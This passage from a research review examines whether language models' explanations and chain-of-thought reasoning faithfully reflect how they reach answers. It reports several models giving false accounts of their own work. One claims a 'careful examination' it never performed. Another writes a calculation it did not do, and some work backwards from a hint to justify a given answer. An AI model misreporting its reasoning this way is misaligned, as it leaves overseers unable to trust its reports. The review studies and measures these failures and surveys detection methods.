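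They tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, collecting ten responses to each question. To exclude random errors, they counted a pair only if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to answer either yes or no more often on similar questions, and its errors on the question it answered less accurately had to be in the same direction.

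| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning limit | 0.04% |

The lowest figure represents only two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of the questions are still ambiguous after their checks, so unclear wording could explain some of the few contradictions in the best models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was low partly because it declined to answer some questions for lack of information. With a much higher reasoning limit, it declined fewer and contradicted itself slightly more often.

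Low rates of inconsistency are encouraging. However, Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model could give the same false reason every time.

They found a clearer kind of false statement in difficult mathematics. One problem asked for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, though its text contains no such examination, and gave the correct answer, *n* = 1. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. Checking only its final answer would not have revealed the problem.

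### Predicting answers to altered questions

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

In one test, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where pork is uncommon. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but misleading about how GPT-4 would answer a similar question.

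The researchers generated altered questions that each explanation seemed to settle, asked people to infer the model's answers, and calculated

precision = altered questions where the reader's inference matches the model's answer / altered questions where the explanation allows an inference.

Precision on yes-or-no questions was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Explanations written before the answer were not clearly better than those written after it. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02), so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more informative.

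This measure doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without it. Later studies therefore ask for a prediction before and after showing the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

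If a reader predicts 80 answers in 100 correctly without explanations and 86 with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues doubt that hint tests will remain useful, because the tests work only while hints can sway the models. Hints still changed an average of 20 to 45 per cent of answers in the models Young tested, so hint tests still work on at least some models. The test by Mayne and colleagues doesn't use hints. They took records from seven public datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and turned each record into a question with two possible answers. For the altered questions, they used similar records that differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as readers.

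Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The average gain was 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas and 43 per cent on diabetes. Perfect prediction was impossible, partly because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. The researchers estimated that this limited the gain for one Qwen model to 78 per cent. Its actual gain was 36 per cent.

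Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models' explanations reflected any special self-knowledge by replacing each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the model that readers predicted | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
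| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was better than one from another family, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The table also shows that the other family's explanation achieved 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, although the model that wrote it had no access to the first model's reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasons that any capable model might give. A model may not need to observe its own computation to have the small remaining advantage. For example, a model that strongly associates age with heart disease will tend both to base its decisions on age and to mention age in its explanations.

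Explanations could also mislead, and between about 6 and 15 per cent of them led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The second choice contradicts that principle, but both choices killed the men, which is consistent with a preference for sparing women.

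The readers in this study were language models, so the gains may differ for people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) makes the same before-and-after comparison with human and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) extends the method to feature attributions put into words, so that researchers can compare them with self-explanations on the same test.

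### What a model says about 36 + 59

An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers without accurately describing how the model reaches them. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, although they had found that it used parallel paths.

The self-explanation is a false description of that computation, not just an incomplete one. Someone who believed it would still correctly predict the answer 95, and the answer to every other sum the model gets right. A false explanation can therefore pass a simulatability test if the method it describes gives the same answers as the model's. In this case, only evidence from inside the network shows that the two methods differ.

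Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain from text in which people describe the school method, but had to develop its own way of getting the answers. The wording of the question may also be part of the reason the model described the school method, since "how did you do that?" often means "how does one do that?", and carrying the one is a good answer to the second question.

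Other examples show that the same model's written reasoning can be accurate in one case and made up in another. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step for the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to that answer. The researchers' method captures only part of what the model computes, so the missing calculation is not conclusive by itself. The backward reasoning is stronger evidence because the researchers could see what the model did instead.

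### Training models to describe their own internals

If models explain themselves badly because they learned from human explanations, developers could train them on facts about their own computation instead. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B. They used existing analysis tools to produce the correct answers to three kinds of question:

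- What does an internal feature respond to? If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".
- How would the output change if the researchers replaced part of the model's activity with its activity on another prompt?
- Would the answer change if they removed certain words from the prompt, such as a hint?

They then trained a copy of the model, along with several other models, to answer such questions about the original. For 1,550 features left out of training, a language model compared the trained models' descriptions with reference labels. They also tested descriptions of the original model's whole internal state at a given word, which the training had not covered. A separate model used each description to predict where the described pattern would be active, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activity, multiplied by 100.

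| Source of the description | Match with reference labels (0–100) | Score on whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Trained Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 70B, best result | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Trained Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Untrained copy, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

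Training clearly helped with the features, and the trained copy did more than look up the nearest label it had seen. On whole internal states, it was only about 6 points better than an untrained copy, though the untrained copy was given five attempts. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can explain itself better than other models can, and report the same pattern for all three kinds of question. But the earlier version of Llama did just as well on the features, so the advantage seems to come from similar internals, not from being the same model. Training also made the copy different from the original it describes.

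Answers to the three kinds of question are not equally reliable. Researchers can check a prediction about removing a hint by removing it and running the model. The reference labels for features, however, are themselves interpretations, which software generates from the text on which a feature is active. The BERT study in the previous section showed that such interpretations can mislead, and a model trained on wrong labels would learn to repeat them.

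Other researchers train models to be more open in their ordinary reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Turpin and co-authors that reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88 to 6 per cent. They also cite earlier work in which training against one kind of bias helped with eight others. Results on biases left out of training matter more, because a model can learn to mention the hints its developers use and still omit other influences on its answer.

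In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the activity in each layer into words at every step of the chain of thought, instead of relying on the model's own account. A classifier then uses this record to detect unfaithful reasoning. They report that the method also works on other datasets and types of model. Unlike a hint test, the record could show where the written reasoning differs from the computation. But the record is also a post hoc explanation, so researchers have to test its faithfulness too.
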